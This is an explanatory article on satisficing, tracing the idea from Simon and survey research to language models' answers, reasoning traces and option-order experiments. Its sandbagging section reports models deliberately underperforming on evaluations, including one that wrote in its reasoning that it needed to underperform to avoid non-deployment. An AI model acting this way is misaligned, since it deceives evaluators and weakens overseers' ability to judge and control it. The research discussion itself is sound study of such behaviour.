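# Satisficing in language model answers, from fast replies to long reasoning traces

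## What satisficing is, and how a language model produces an answer

Satisficing means settling for an answer that seems good enough when the answerer could have produced a better one with more work. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, gave the word its technical meaning in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they cannot examine every option. Survey researchers borrowed it in the 1980s to explain careless answers to questionnaires. The idea is now relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can reply at once or write at length about a question first, though writing more may not always involve more real work.

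In 1980 interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, showed about a third of their 1,468 respondents a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have, including good manners, honesty, self-control and an interest in how and why things happen. These respondents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not important at all". A careful respondent might think about the children she knows, notice that she minds dishonesty more than untidiness, and vary her ratings accordingly. A careless one sees that all thirteen qualities sound good and rates every one "extremely important". The interviewer can't tell from the form that he was careless, because each rating is reasonable by itself.

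Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found in *Satisficing* that almost 10 percent of respondents had given every quality the same rating, and another 10.9 percent had varied their ratings on only one or two. Earlier research on parents' values, which made people rank the qualities, had found that those who prize conformity in a child tend to care less about self-direction. In the ratings, the correlation between the two sets of values was only −0.12. It strengthened, to −0.47 at most, as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who barely varied their ratings.

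Identical ratings don't prove carelessness, though, because some people may sincerely think all thirteen qualities matter equally. Krosnick and Alwin conceded that they had no clear-cut way to tell who was satisficing, and they used the spread of a person's ratings as a crude measure of effort. The stronger correlation doesn't prove carelessness either, because removing people who rate everything alike would tend to strengthen it whatever their reasons.

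### Simon's stopping rule

In a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described a decision maker who has to search for options because they are not given in advance. This person starts with an aspiration level, a notion of how good an option ought to be, then takes the first option that reaches it and stops searching. The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce.

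Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) uses the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but can reasonably treat both as satisfactory because he often has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. In principle, the best price to hold out for on any given day is the sale price he can expect if the house stays unsold that day and he goes on setting the best possible price afterwards. To calculate it, he would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. A real seller doesn't know these probabilities, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

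Simon also tried the approach on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight for each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. He looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, which cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

With a stopping rule like this, the result depends on the order in which options appear. If two offers would both pass, the searcher takes whichever comes first. This order effect explains much of the later interest in the order of survey answers.

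Simon's seller can't compute the best price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon on people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". Careless survey respondents, however, could usually rate thirteen qualities with some thought, but they don't bother. Satisficing is often sensible in Simon's theory, but in survey research it is a source of error.

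### Four steps, and how people cut them short

In a 1991 article, the political psychologist Jon Krosnick developed the borrowed idea of satisficing into a fuller theory. He built on Tourangeau and Rasinski's *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), which describes four steps in answering an attitude question. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, integrates them into a judgment, and selects the response that fits.

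A respondent who carries out all four with full care is optimizing, in the vocabulary of Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*. They describe two ways of falling short. In weak satisficing the person goes through every step, only less thoroughly, and offers the first answer that seems acceptable. Strong satisficing drops retrieval and integration altogether. The respondent glances at the question and picks something that will look reasonable, perhaps taking a cue from the wording, or picks arbitrarily if the wording offers no cue. Applied to the card of child qualities, the differences look like this:

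| Step | Optimizing | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Works out what "important" is asking | Settles for a rough reading | Skims the words |
| Retrieve | Recalls children, upbringing, past opinions | Recalls one or two things and stops | Skips the step |
| Integrate | Weighs the memories into a view of each quality | Forms a hasty impression | Skips the step |
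| Select | Finds the scale point that matches the view | Takes the first point that seems acceptable | Takes a point that looks defensible, or any point |

Krosnick and Presser place optimizing and strong satisficing at opposite ends of a continuum, with many degrees of thoroughness between them. A person can also move along it during an interview. Someone who agreed to take part out of curiosity, or to be helpful, may have satisfied that wish after ten questions, with forty still to answer.

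Researchers can't observe these steps directly, so they look for signs of satisficing in the answers. The usual signs of weak satisficing are a preference for options because of their place in the list and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Signs of strong satisficing include giving every item in a set the same rating (non-differentiation), answering "don't know" when the respondent could have formed an opinion, and choosing at random (mental coin-flipping). Krosnick added a preference for keeping things as they are, when a policy question offers that option.

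Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation. People sometimes say "don't know" because they don't know, or agree with a statement because they believe it. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of satisficing, so researchers mostly compare groups or versions of a question. If "don't know" becomes more common when the same question comes at the end of a tiring interview, ignorance is a poor explanation for the increase.

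### Difficulty, ability and motivation

The theory is useful because it predicts when satisficing should be more or less likely, based on three conditions.

Task difficulty depends on the question and the setting. A question is harder if its wording is obscure or it asks about events from long ago, and a setting is harder if the interviewer reads too fast or there is a television in the room. Ability means skill at complex thinking and practice at thinking about the particular topic. A person who already holds a view on the topic has less to work out. Motivation depends on whether the person enjoys thinking, cares about the subject and believes the survey will have useful consequences. It falls as the person gets tired, and an interviewer can lower it by hinting that careful answers aren't necessary.

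Krosnick put the three together in a formula, which Roberts and colleagues, in *Satisficing in Surveys* (2019), give as:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

Here p is the probability of satisficing and the three a's are weights. The equation is a schema, not a law fitted to data. Difficulty, ability and motivation have no natural units, and the three weights combine into a single constant, a₁/(a₂a₃), so no experiment could use this equation to estimate each weight separately. The equation also allows values of p above 1, which are impossible for a probability.

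What the formula does express is a claim about how the conditions combine. Krosnick allowed that their effects might simply add up, but thought it more likely that they multiply. Take made-up numbers, with every weight set to 1 and ability at 2. For a respondent with motivation 2, raising difficulty from 1 to 2 moves the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5. For a bored respondent with motivation 1, the same change moves it from 0.5 to 1. The harder question does twice the damage to the bored respondent. (Raise difficulty to 3 and his "probability" of satisficing comes out at 1.5, which is why the numbers are good only for illustration.)

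The child-qualities data gave the theory an early test, with mixed results. Better-educated people varied their ratings more, which fits the prediction about ability, but the correlation between education and the spread of a person's ratings was a modest 0.25. Parents were expected to care more about the topic than people without children, and so to take more trouble over their ratings, but Krosnick and Alwin found no significant difference between the two groups. Being a parent is a loose measure of motivation for this task, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, though it does show that a plausible guess about what motivates people can be wrong.

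### How well the predictions have held up in people

By 2015, researchers had tested parts of the theory many times. Roberts and colleagues identified 141 English-language journal articles, published from 1987 onward, that compared the quality of survey answers between groups or conditions. About two-thirds reported experiments that gave different people different versions of a question.

Of the 78 articles that examined task difficulty, 74 percent reported a statistically significant effect. The figure was 68 percent of 57 articles for motivation and 61 percent of 64 for ability. Significance alone says nothing about direction, however, and the picture gets patchier once one asks whether the effects ran the way the theory predicts:

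| Sign of satisficing | Articles that studied it | Effects as predicted | Effects in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by position in the list | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" or no opinion | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing with any statement | 24 | 8 | 6 |

Position effects and "don't know" answers behave more or less as predicted. For identical ratings and acquiescence, the predicted effects only slightly outnumber the contrary ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people agree with statements for many reasons unrelated to effort, including cultural ones. They also point out that researchers have built their measures in very different ways, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

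The claim that the conditions multiply each other's effects has the least support. Only 64 of the articles looked at more than one kind of condition and so could have tested it, and half of those reported a significant interaction. Some of the other half may have tested for one, found nothing significant and not reported the result.

A count like this gives a large, careful experiment the same weight as a small, sloppy one. Journals also prefer to publish positive results, so the true record is probably somewhat worse than the percentages suggest. Some of the mixed evidence isn't quite a fair test of the theory, because in roughly two-fifths of the articles the researchers hadn't explicitly set out to work with it. The reviewers then had to decide which of the theory's conditions a study had varied. They found this hardest for motivation, where two people coding the same article agreed only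 two-thirds of the time.

The review's more serious complaint is about how researchers have used the theory. Very few measured satisficing directly. Most inferred it from patterns such as identical ratings, which they assumed it had caused. When a predicted effect failed to appear, they tended to conclude that satisficing hadn't occurred in that survey, rather than question the theory. Roberts and colleagues saw little interest in trying to falsify it. They also noted that hardly anyone had asked whether people cut corners deliberately or without noticing. The theory is therefore a useful source of predictions for language models, some with decent support in people, but the problem of how to measure satisficing remains unsolved.

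### How a language model answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer is what accumulates when this loop repeats until the model produces a token that signals the end. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is a product:

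P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each token depends on the question and on everything the model has already written.

Suppose someone asks a model the child-qualities question and requests only ratings. In a fast reply, the first rating comes immediately after the question, so the model has to do any interpreting, retrieving and weighing for it in the calculation that produces the rating's first token. In a standard model, the size of that calculation hardly depends on how hard the question is. Later ratings can draw on the earlier ones, which are now part of the text. This helps with consistency, but a run of "extremely important" ratings can also make another "extremely important" more likely.

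A model can also write a reasoning trace, which is text in which it works through the question before giving its final answer. It might compare honesty with neatness, try out a set of ratings and revise them. Each token in the trace adds another round of computation, and the results remain in the text, where they can inform later tokens. This is the main way a model can use more computation on one question than on another. Many products hide the trace or show only a summary, so a user may see the same kind of short answer whether or not the model wrote a trace.

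With a trace in the middle, the probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the traces the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

If the last term changes with the content of the trace, the reasoning has some influence on the answer; otherwise it has none, however thoughtful it reads.

Several developers let users adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. One way to build this setting is to show the model the level during training and reward shorter traces at lower levels. A higher setting generally produces a longer trace but doesn't fix its length, because the model still ends the trace by producing a particular token. It may produce that token early if the question looks easy.

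Training determines which tokens are likely. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Further training rewards some answers over others. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. In a more direct method, used for mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each result against a known solution or a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

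Long reasoning traces come largely from that second kind of reward. Attempts that work through a hard problem in writing succeed more often, so training makes such writing more common. But the reward usually depends only on the final result, so a trace full of unnecessary text gets the same reward as a concise one if both reach the right answer, unless the developer also penalizes length. Rewards based on preference have a different weakness, because a judge can reward only what looks good to the judge. The child-qualities question has no answer key for a program to check against. Someone comparing two replies to it sees the ratings and perhaps an explanation, and may prefer the reply with a fluent explanation even if its ratings would have been the same without one.

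## When a model's poor answer counts as satisficing

Satisficing theory can apply to a language model only if the model could have done more work on a question than it did. This condition is easy to meet, because a model can write a long reasoning trace, a short one or none at all. Training can also create something like Simon's aspiration level. If a developer rewards programs for passing a set of tests, a clumsy program that passes gets the same reward as an elegant one, so the model gets no extra reward for improving a program that already passes.

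A model labeling texts for a researcher might pick a label because it is common, or because its token is likely by default, and the label could still be correct. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, compares this to the shortcuts survey respondents take. Experts had classed 79 percent of the biomedical papers in Li's data as new findings, so a model could agree with them that often by giving every paper that label without using the abstracts. Li therefore borrows checks from survey design, such as shuffling the options, to find labels that are unreliable even when they are correct.

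The comparison with people is a good reason to look for satisficing in models, but it doesn't show that they satisfice. A model might change its label when the options are reordered because it has a built-in bias toward option A. The theory also attributes people's satisficing to conditions, such as waning interest, that may have no equivalent in a machine.

### Ability, motivation and cost in a model

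A model's closest equivalent to a respondent's ability is what it can solve under the best conditions found so far, with clear instructions, plenty of tokens and a high effort setting. This estimate is always provisional because someone may find a better prompt. If a question and its answer appeared many times in training, the model may answer correctly with almost no work, like a respondent who already holds a view on the topic.

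Survey researchers can estimate a respondent's ability from education, which they record separately from the answers. People who test a model usually have only its answers, so they need to estimate its ability from one set of attempts and look for satisficing in another.

Motivation would cover anything in the prompt or the training that changes how much work the model does. In people, motivation is partly a lasting taste for thinking and partly something that varies from survey to survey. Training could correspond to the lasting part, since it sets the model's usual habits. The prompt could correspond to the part that varies, and an experimenter might use it to tell the model that the answer matters. Rewards that give credit for a lucky guess but not for "I don't know" would also count as part of motivation.

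The claim that motivated models work harder is circular if motivation means whatever increases the work. To make the claim testable, an experimenter has to say in advance which prompts should increase the work, then measure the work separately from the quality of the answers. A prompt that only makes the reply sound more earnest has changed its style, not the amount of work.

The analogy with people is weakest when it comes to the burden of extra effort. People often find mental effort unpleasant, so hard questions tempt them to skimp. A model's user pays for extra tokens and waits longer for the answer, but nothing comparable happens to the model. That expense and delay can still affect the model through a token limit, which stops it from writing more, or a length penalty during training, which makes shorter text more likely afterward.

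*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such penalties, introduced because early chatbots were wordy, left later models too brief even for users who ask for more. It adds that human reviewers may have encouraged short answers to save themselves reading time. Both explanations are guesses about how developers trained the models, but they show how pressure to be brief during training could shape a model's answers without anything resembling a dislike of effort.

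If this is right, the theory shouldn't predict the same behavior from every model, because a developer who doesn't penalize long answers removes one obvious reason for a model to skimp.

Task difficulty applies to models more easily, because obscure wording or a long chain of steps makes a question harder for them too. But harder questions are also more often beyond a model's ability, so a rise in errors on them is weak evidence of satisficing.

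Tiredness and boredom have no clear counterpart in a language model, whose weights are the same at the fortieth question as at the first. Its answers may still get worse, because its input by then includes thirty-nine earlier questions and answers, which can distract it from the new question or set a pattern for its answer. Deleting the earlier text might help, but a pause, which would help a tired person, would not. Krosnick and Presser also list altruism, self-expression and emotional catharsis among people's reasons for answering with care, and these are equally hard to match to anything in a model.

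### A working definition

Experimenters can use a narrower definition. A model satisfices when it gives a worse answer than it can give if asked differently or allowed to do more work.

"The same model" means the same weights, while the prompt, the effort setting and the randomness in choosing tokens may vary. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 85 percent under the best conditions the testers can find. The recoverable shortfall is

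best accuracy − usual accuracy = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25

The remaining 15 percent are questions that nobody has got the model to answer, and satisficing is a poor explanation for those.

The better answer has to be repeatable. If a model guesses blindly among four options and a tester tries twenty prompts, with a fresh guess each time, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 percent. To avoid mistaking luck for ability, the tester should try the successful prompt again on new questions. The prompt also mustn't give away the answer. "Check whether you carried the one" may lead the model to do more work on a sum, but it also reveals where the mistake is.

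The definition works best where people agree on what makes one answer better than another. It is harder to apply to the child-qualities question, because a model's ratings have no answer key and it isn't obvious whose values they should reflect. A researcher could test whether the ratings stay the same when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter, but a model may give stable ratings without much thought.

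The definition also doesn't catch every shortcut. A model that labels every paper a new finding is right about most of them, and those answers can't be improved. Its answers fall short only on the papers that should have a different label.

### Inability, learned preferences and deliberate underperformance

A model that lacks the knowledge or skill to answer will fail however much work it does. On a multiple-choice test, its score should be close to chance. Clinicians testing for feigned impairment interpret a score well below chance differently, because a person must have some idea which answers are right to avoid them that consistently. Cacioli (2026) applied this reasoning to language models in *Below-Chance Blindness*, but cautioned that it is less secure there than with people, since a model could also score below chance by following an instruction or exploiting the structure of the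 options.

Repeated failure is only provisional evidence that a model can't do a task, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. A model might also fail to multiply two large numbers in a fast reply, but succeed if it can write out several steps. The working definition counts this failure as a shortfall because more work would fix it, even though the model had no room to do that work. Satisficing is therefore clearest when a model could have kept reasoning but stopped.

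A learned preference for certain words or positions can resemble satisficing even more closely. Training may have made the token "A" more likely than "D" whatever the question, and earlier research that Cacioli cites traces much of the bias in multiple-choice answers to such preferences. Researchers can isolate a preference like this by offering options with no content, so that the model has no reason to choose one over another, however much work it does.

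With real questions, satisficing and a preference for one option can overlap as explanations. If a model works out that the answer is D, a slight preference for A hardly matters, but if it does little work, that preference may decide the answer. The model would then be satisficing by settling for the option it prefers. The preference is a separate explanation when it persists however much work the model does, or when the model couldn't have found the answer anyway.

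Deliberate underperformance is also called sandbagging, which van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Sandbagging* as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". They instructed models to answer wrongly where a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that the models readily gave the right answers under control instructions. A sandbagging model therefore does better when prompted differently, so improvement under a new prompt can't by itself distinguish sandbagging from satisficing.

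Satisficing and sandbagging differ in the reason for the poor answer. A sandbagging model has an instruction or goal that favors doing badly, and it may work out the right answer before giving a different one. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a second experiment, in which researchers told a model that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that instruction, and wrote in its reasoning trace that it needed to underperform. Few cases are this clear, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that in a real audit it would be hard to tell sandbagging from an ordinary failure to draw out a model's best work.

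Cacioli's experiment shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Three small models answered 2,000 ten-option questions with a single letter and no reasoning. When Cacioli told them to underperform deliberately, none scored significantly below the 10 percent expected by chance in any subject. Two of them mostly gave the same answers as before. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but mainly by choosing E and F regardless of which option was right. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E. When told instead to pick the least likely option, one of the other models, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell to 2.4 percent in economics, so it evidently could avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform hadn't made it do so.

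*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether those questions simply had tempting wrong answers at E and F. It rotated the options so that every position held different content. Llama-3-8B, again told to underperform, chose E about as often after the rotation (49.9 percent of questions) as before it (51.2 percent). But it chose the same letter both times for only 37.3 percent of questions, below the 50 percent threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for concluding that a model follows position alone.

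So a model that was sandbagging on instruction produced answers that look like a learned preference, and also like strong satisficing, where a person picks any option that will do. This is one small model under a blunt instruction, and a more capable one might avoid right answers by their content. Still, a preference for certain letters clearly can't identify its own cause. Changing the conditions does more to separate the explanations, though the predictions below are tendencies with exceptions:

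| Explanation | With more work | With the options rearranged | With no reason to do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Answers improve | Some answers change, mostly when the model does little work | Little changes |
| Inability | Answers stay poor | Guesses may change | Little changes |
| Learned preference | The preference may persist | Choices tend to follow the label or position | Little changes |
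| Deliberate underperformance | Answers may stay poor | Choices may follow position, or avoid the right content | Answers improve |

### When stopping early is sensible

A model can also leave a recoverable shortfall because more reasoning isn't worth its cost. Imagine that a model reasons in blocks of equal length. Its accuracy is 0.60 with no reasoning, and rises to 0.75, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.89 after one, two, three and four blocks. A right answer is worth 1 and each block costs 0.05. The net value of stopping after k blocks is then

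net value = (value of a right answer × accuracy after k blocks) − 0.05k

| Blocks | Accuracy | Accuracy gained | Net value if a right answer is worth 1 | Net value if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | **0.73** | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.72 | **1.59** |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.58 |

A cost-weighing optimizer continues as long as the next block adds more than it costs. (Survey researchers use "optimizing" differently, to mean taking full care however much effort it takes.) The third block would add 0.04 and cost 0.05, so the optimizer stops after two. A satisficer that accepts any accuracy of at least 0.70 stops after one.

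If the stakes double, so that a right answer is worth 2, the third block adds 0.08 in value, which exceeds its penalty of 0.05, and the optimizer goes on to three blocks. The satisficer stops where it did before, because 0.75 still clears its threshold. Halving the penalty per block instead would have the same effects.

In all of these cases, the model stops before its accuracy reaches 0.89. The optimizer could answer more accurately with a longer trace, but the gain would be smaller than the penalty for the added length. Stopping early is therefore not by itself evidence of satisficing. A user who would accept the length of all four blocks for a more accurate answer gets a worse answer than necessary from the optimizer, but the problem may be the penalty that the developer set during training.

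We also can't tell from a single stopping point which rule produced it. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.80 would stop after two blocks, exactly where the optimizer stops at the original stakes. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions*, point out that the optimal search rule is often a satisficing one. In a classic puzzle, an employer sees job candidates in random order and can't return to anyone she has passed over. To maximize her chance of hiring the best one, she should pass over the first 37 percent, then take the first candidate who beats all of those. Because of such overlaps, Artinger and colleagues argue that outcomes alone can't show whether someone is using an aspiration level, and that researchers have to study the search itself.

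Varying the stakes helps, but it isn't conclusive either. Simon allowed aspiration levels to change, so a satisficer could raise its threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 when the stakes doubled and go on to three blocks, like the optimizer. A model might also not reason for longer when the stakes rise because its training never connected statements about stakes with longer reasoning.

The example assumes that more reasoning always helps at least a little, which isn't always true. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) varied the length of reasoning in seven models on deeply uncertain questions, such as one-off forecasts and moral dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Comparison questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clearest in the capable mid-sized and larger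 models, less certain in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy on a moral dilemma depends heavily on the scoring scheme, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But where longer reasoning does lower accuracy, a model that stops early gives the better answer, so it isn't satisficing by the working definition.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

"Settling" and "good enough" describe human behavior, and some researchers object to applying such terms to models. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, raise this objection to "sycophancy", the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. They argue that a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. They also worry that someone who thinks of the model as a flatterer may try to teach it to behave better and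 overlook the rewards that made agreement so common.

The objection applies at least as well to satisficing. Respondents satisfice to save themselves effort. If a model has no effort to save, calling it a satisficer could lead researchers to look for ways to motivate it when they should be examining its length penalty.

Even experts make this sort of mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which phrases like "the model's reasoning" led them to overestimate what AI systems could do. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that researchers increasingly describe models in human terms. They accept that such terms are often useful, but think the assumptions behind them can limit what researchers try. For example, they question the assumption that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

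The reply is that a behavioral definition needs no motives. The working definition compares one model's answers under different conditions, and a researcher can apply it without any view on whether the model wants anything. Germani and Spitale ask for something similar when they recommend "complacency", partly because researchers can measure it, for example by counting how often a model accepts a false premise. (In ordinary speech complacency is a human failing too, so their own term doesn't entirely escape the objection.)

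Satisficing already has a life outside human psychology. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, use the word for foraging animals and for a simple learning rule, which chooses repeatedly between options such as slot machines. The rule gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest:

score = share of past plays × (average payout − aspiration level)

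Suppose machine A has had 80 percent of the plays and pays 0.6 on average, while machine B has had 20 percent and pays 0.7. With an aspiration level of 0.5, A scores 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, so the rule stays with A even though B has paid better. If the aspiration level rises to 0.8, the scores become −0.16 and −0.02, and the rule switches to B. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, and it doesn't involve laziness.

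Philosophers have treated beliefs in a similar way. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that apply when a system behaves as if it had a belief or desire, whether or not it has a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) stresses that this definition is stipulated, so it doesn't establish what models are really like. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes conscious experience from states that can be understood in undemanding terms, arguably including belief and desire. Boredom, as people feel it, is presumably a conscious experience, which is another reason to leave it out of the definition of satisficing.

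The term "satisficing" explains less when it is defined without reference to motives. Saying that a bored survey respondent satisficed partly explains his answer, because it implies that he could have thought harder but didn't care to. When the term is applied to a model, it describes a shortfall and leaves the cause open. The respondent might try harder if he learned that his answers would affect a local school, but calling a model a satisficer gives no reason to expect the same from it.

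## Experiments that change the order and wording of options

Survey researchers often look for careless answering with a split ballot. They divide respondents at random into two groups and give each group a different form of the same question, perhaps with the options in reverse order. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the form of the question must have caused the difference. A difference caused by order, wording or labels that shouldn't matter is called a format effect.

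A language model can answer both forms of a question, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the other. Researchers can therefore count the individual questions on which its answer changes. A total can hide these changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives an example, using questions that allowed the model to decline to choose. The overall rate of declining under one fixed order of options was within about 0.2 percentage points of the average over different orders. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, the order alone determined whether the model declined.

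A model's answer can also change by chance. To account for this, researchers either have the model always choose the most likely token or ask each version of the question many times.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered A, which was heat. When the testers moved heat to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A and was wrong all three times. The content of the options still affected the probabilities, though. In those three versions, heat kept between 32 and 44 percent of the probability, option A took the rest, and the other two options got practically none.

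### One labeling task, changed in three ways

Li ran the most direct test of satisficing theory on models. Three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), sorted 816 biomedical abstracts by their main contribution. Each model could write only one token, so these were fast replies in the strictest sense. Li then changed the question in three ways, which this simplified example illustrates:

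| Version | Question | Options, in printed order | Consistent reply for a new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which kind of contribution does the paper mainly make? | A. Method; B. Finding; C. Theory | B |
| Option randomization | The same | A. Finding; B. Theory; C. Method | A |
| Position randomization | The same | B. Finding; C. Theory; A. Method | B |
| Reverse validation | Which kinds of contribution does the paper not mainly make? | A. Finding or theory; B. Method or theory; C. Method or finding | B |

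Option randomization moves the answer texts but keeps the letters in place, while position randomization moves each text together with its letter. A model that always answered A would choose a different text under option randomization but not under position randomization. A model that always took the first option on the page would choose a different text under both.

The smallest model changed between 10.5 and 25.4 percent of its labels, depending on the intervention. The largest changed a little over 5 percent on average. Because each paper has only one expert label, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. If 25.4 percent of the labels change, accuracy averaged over the two versions can't be higher than 87.3 percent.

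Reordering the answer options can change a study's conclusions. Li used labels from language models to test whether technical advances attract fewer citations than new findings. The smallest model's original labels showed no significant difference, but its labels after one reshuffling of the options did.

Li also measured how clearly each model separated the categories. For every paper, the model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each category. Li rescaled the three "yes" probabilities to add up to 1 and compared them with an even split:

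R = Σ pᵢ ln(3pᵢ)

An even split gives R = 0, and probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 give about 0.36. Li treats any R of 0.36 or less as unreliable. For one paper on predators and prey, the largest model gave probabilities of 0.498 to "new finding", 0.384 to "technical advance" and 0.117 to "interesting hypothesis". Its top choice matched the experts' label, but R was 0.13.

According to Li's abstract, about half of the correct labels in rare categories are unreliable in this sense, but in the detailed results that figure fits only the smallest model. Among the 62 papers that experts called interesting hypotheses, the share of unreliable labels, counting correct and incorrect ones together, was 59.7 percent for the smallest model, 12.9 percent for the middle one and 16.1 percent for the largest.

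A low R doesn't show that a model did too little work. Li acknowledges, for example, that a paper that builds a computer model of predators and prey may lie between a new finding and a technical advance. Reverse validation has a similar problem. It adds a negation and pairs up the labels, so a model may fail because the question is harder. Most importantly, Li never let the models do more work, so the experiment found unstable answers but couldn't show that a reasoning trace would have improved them.

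### Models and human survey biases

If models satisficed the way people do, their answers should shift in the same directions as people's. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this on nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions, based on surveys by the Pew Research Center, and collected 50 answers to each version. One pair asked how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, with "Essential" at the top in one version and at the bottom in the other. People reading such a list tend to favor options near the top.

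As a control, the researchers also added typing errors and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people's answers. If a model's answers shift as readily after a few typos as they do when the list of options is reversed, both shifts may come from a general sensitivity to small changes in the text.

No model showed the human pattern across all five biases in the study, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to at least some of the typos. Llama 2 70B came closest, but typos still shifted its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. Training on human preferences made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to typos.

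These models are now several generations old, and some later results differ. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes research with World Values Survey questions in which models' sensitivity to wording did mirror human biases.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models, like people, accept a statement more often when asked if they agree with it than when asked a neutral question. Five models answered 37,975 question variations, drawn from nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral form might ask whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, all five models accepted the statement less often when asked if they agreed than when asked the neutral question. The results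 in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concluded that the English answers leaned toward the word "no", regardless of whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The evidence was that four of the five models said "no" to the "disagree" form more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral form. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option, so that is the wrong comparison. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions look different when they are lined up by meaning:

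| Model | Chose the statement in the neutral form | Accepted it when asked "do you agree?" | Accepted it when asked "do you disagree?" | "Yes" answers across the last two forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

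A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of the two questions in each agree/disagree pair, or 50 percent of the time. Four models answered "yes" more often. So the lean toward "no" appears when comparing the "agree" form with the neutral form, but disappears for most models when comparing "agree" with "disagree". The neutral form may also be slightly biased, since it listed the statement's option first, which could have raised that option's count.

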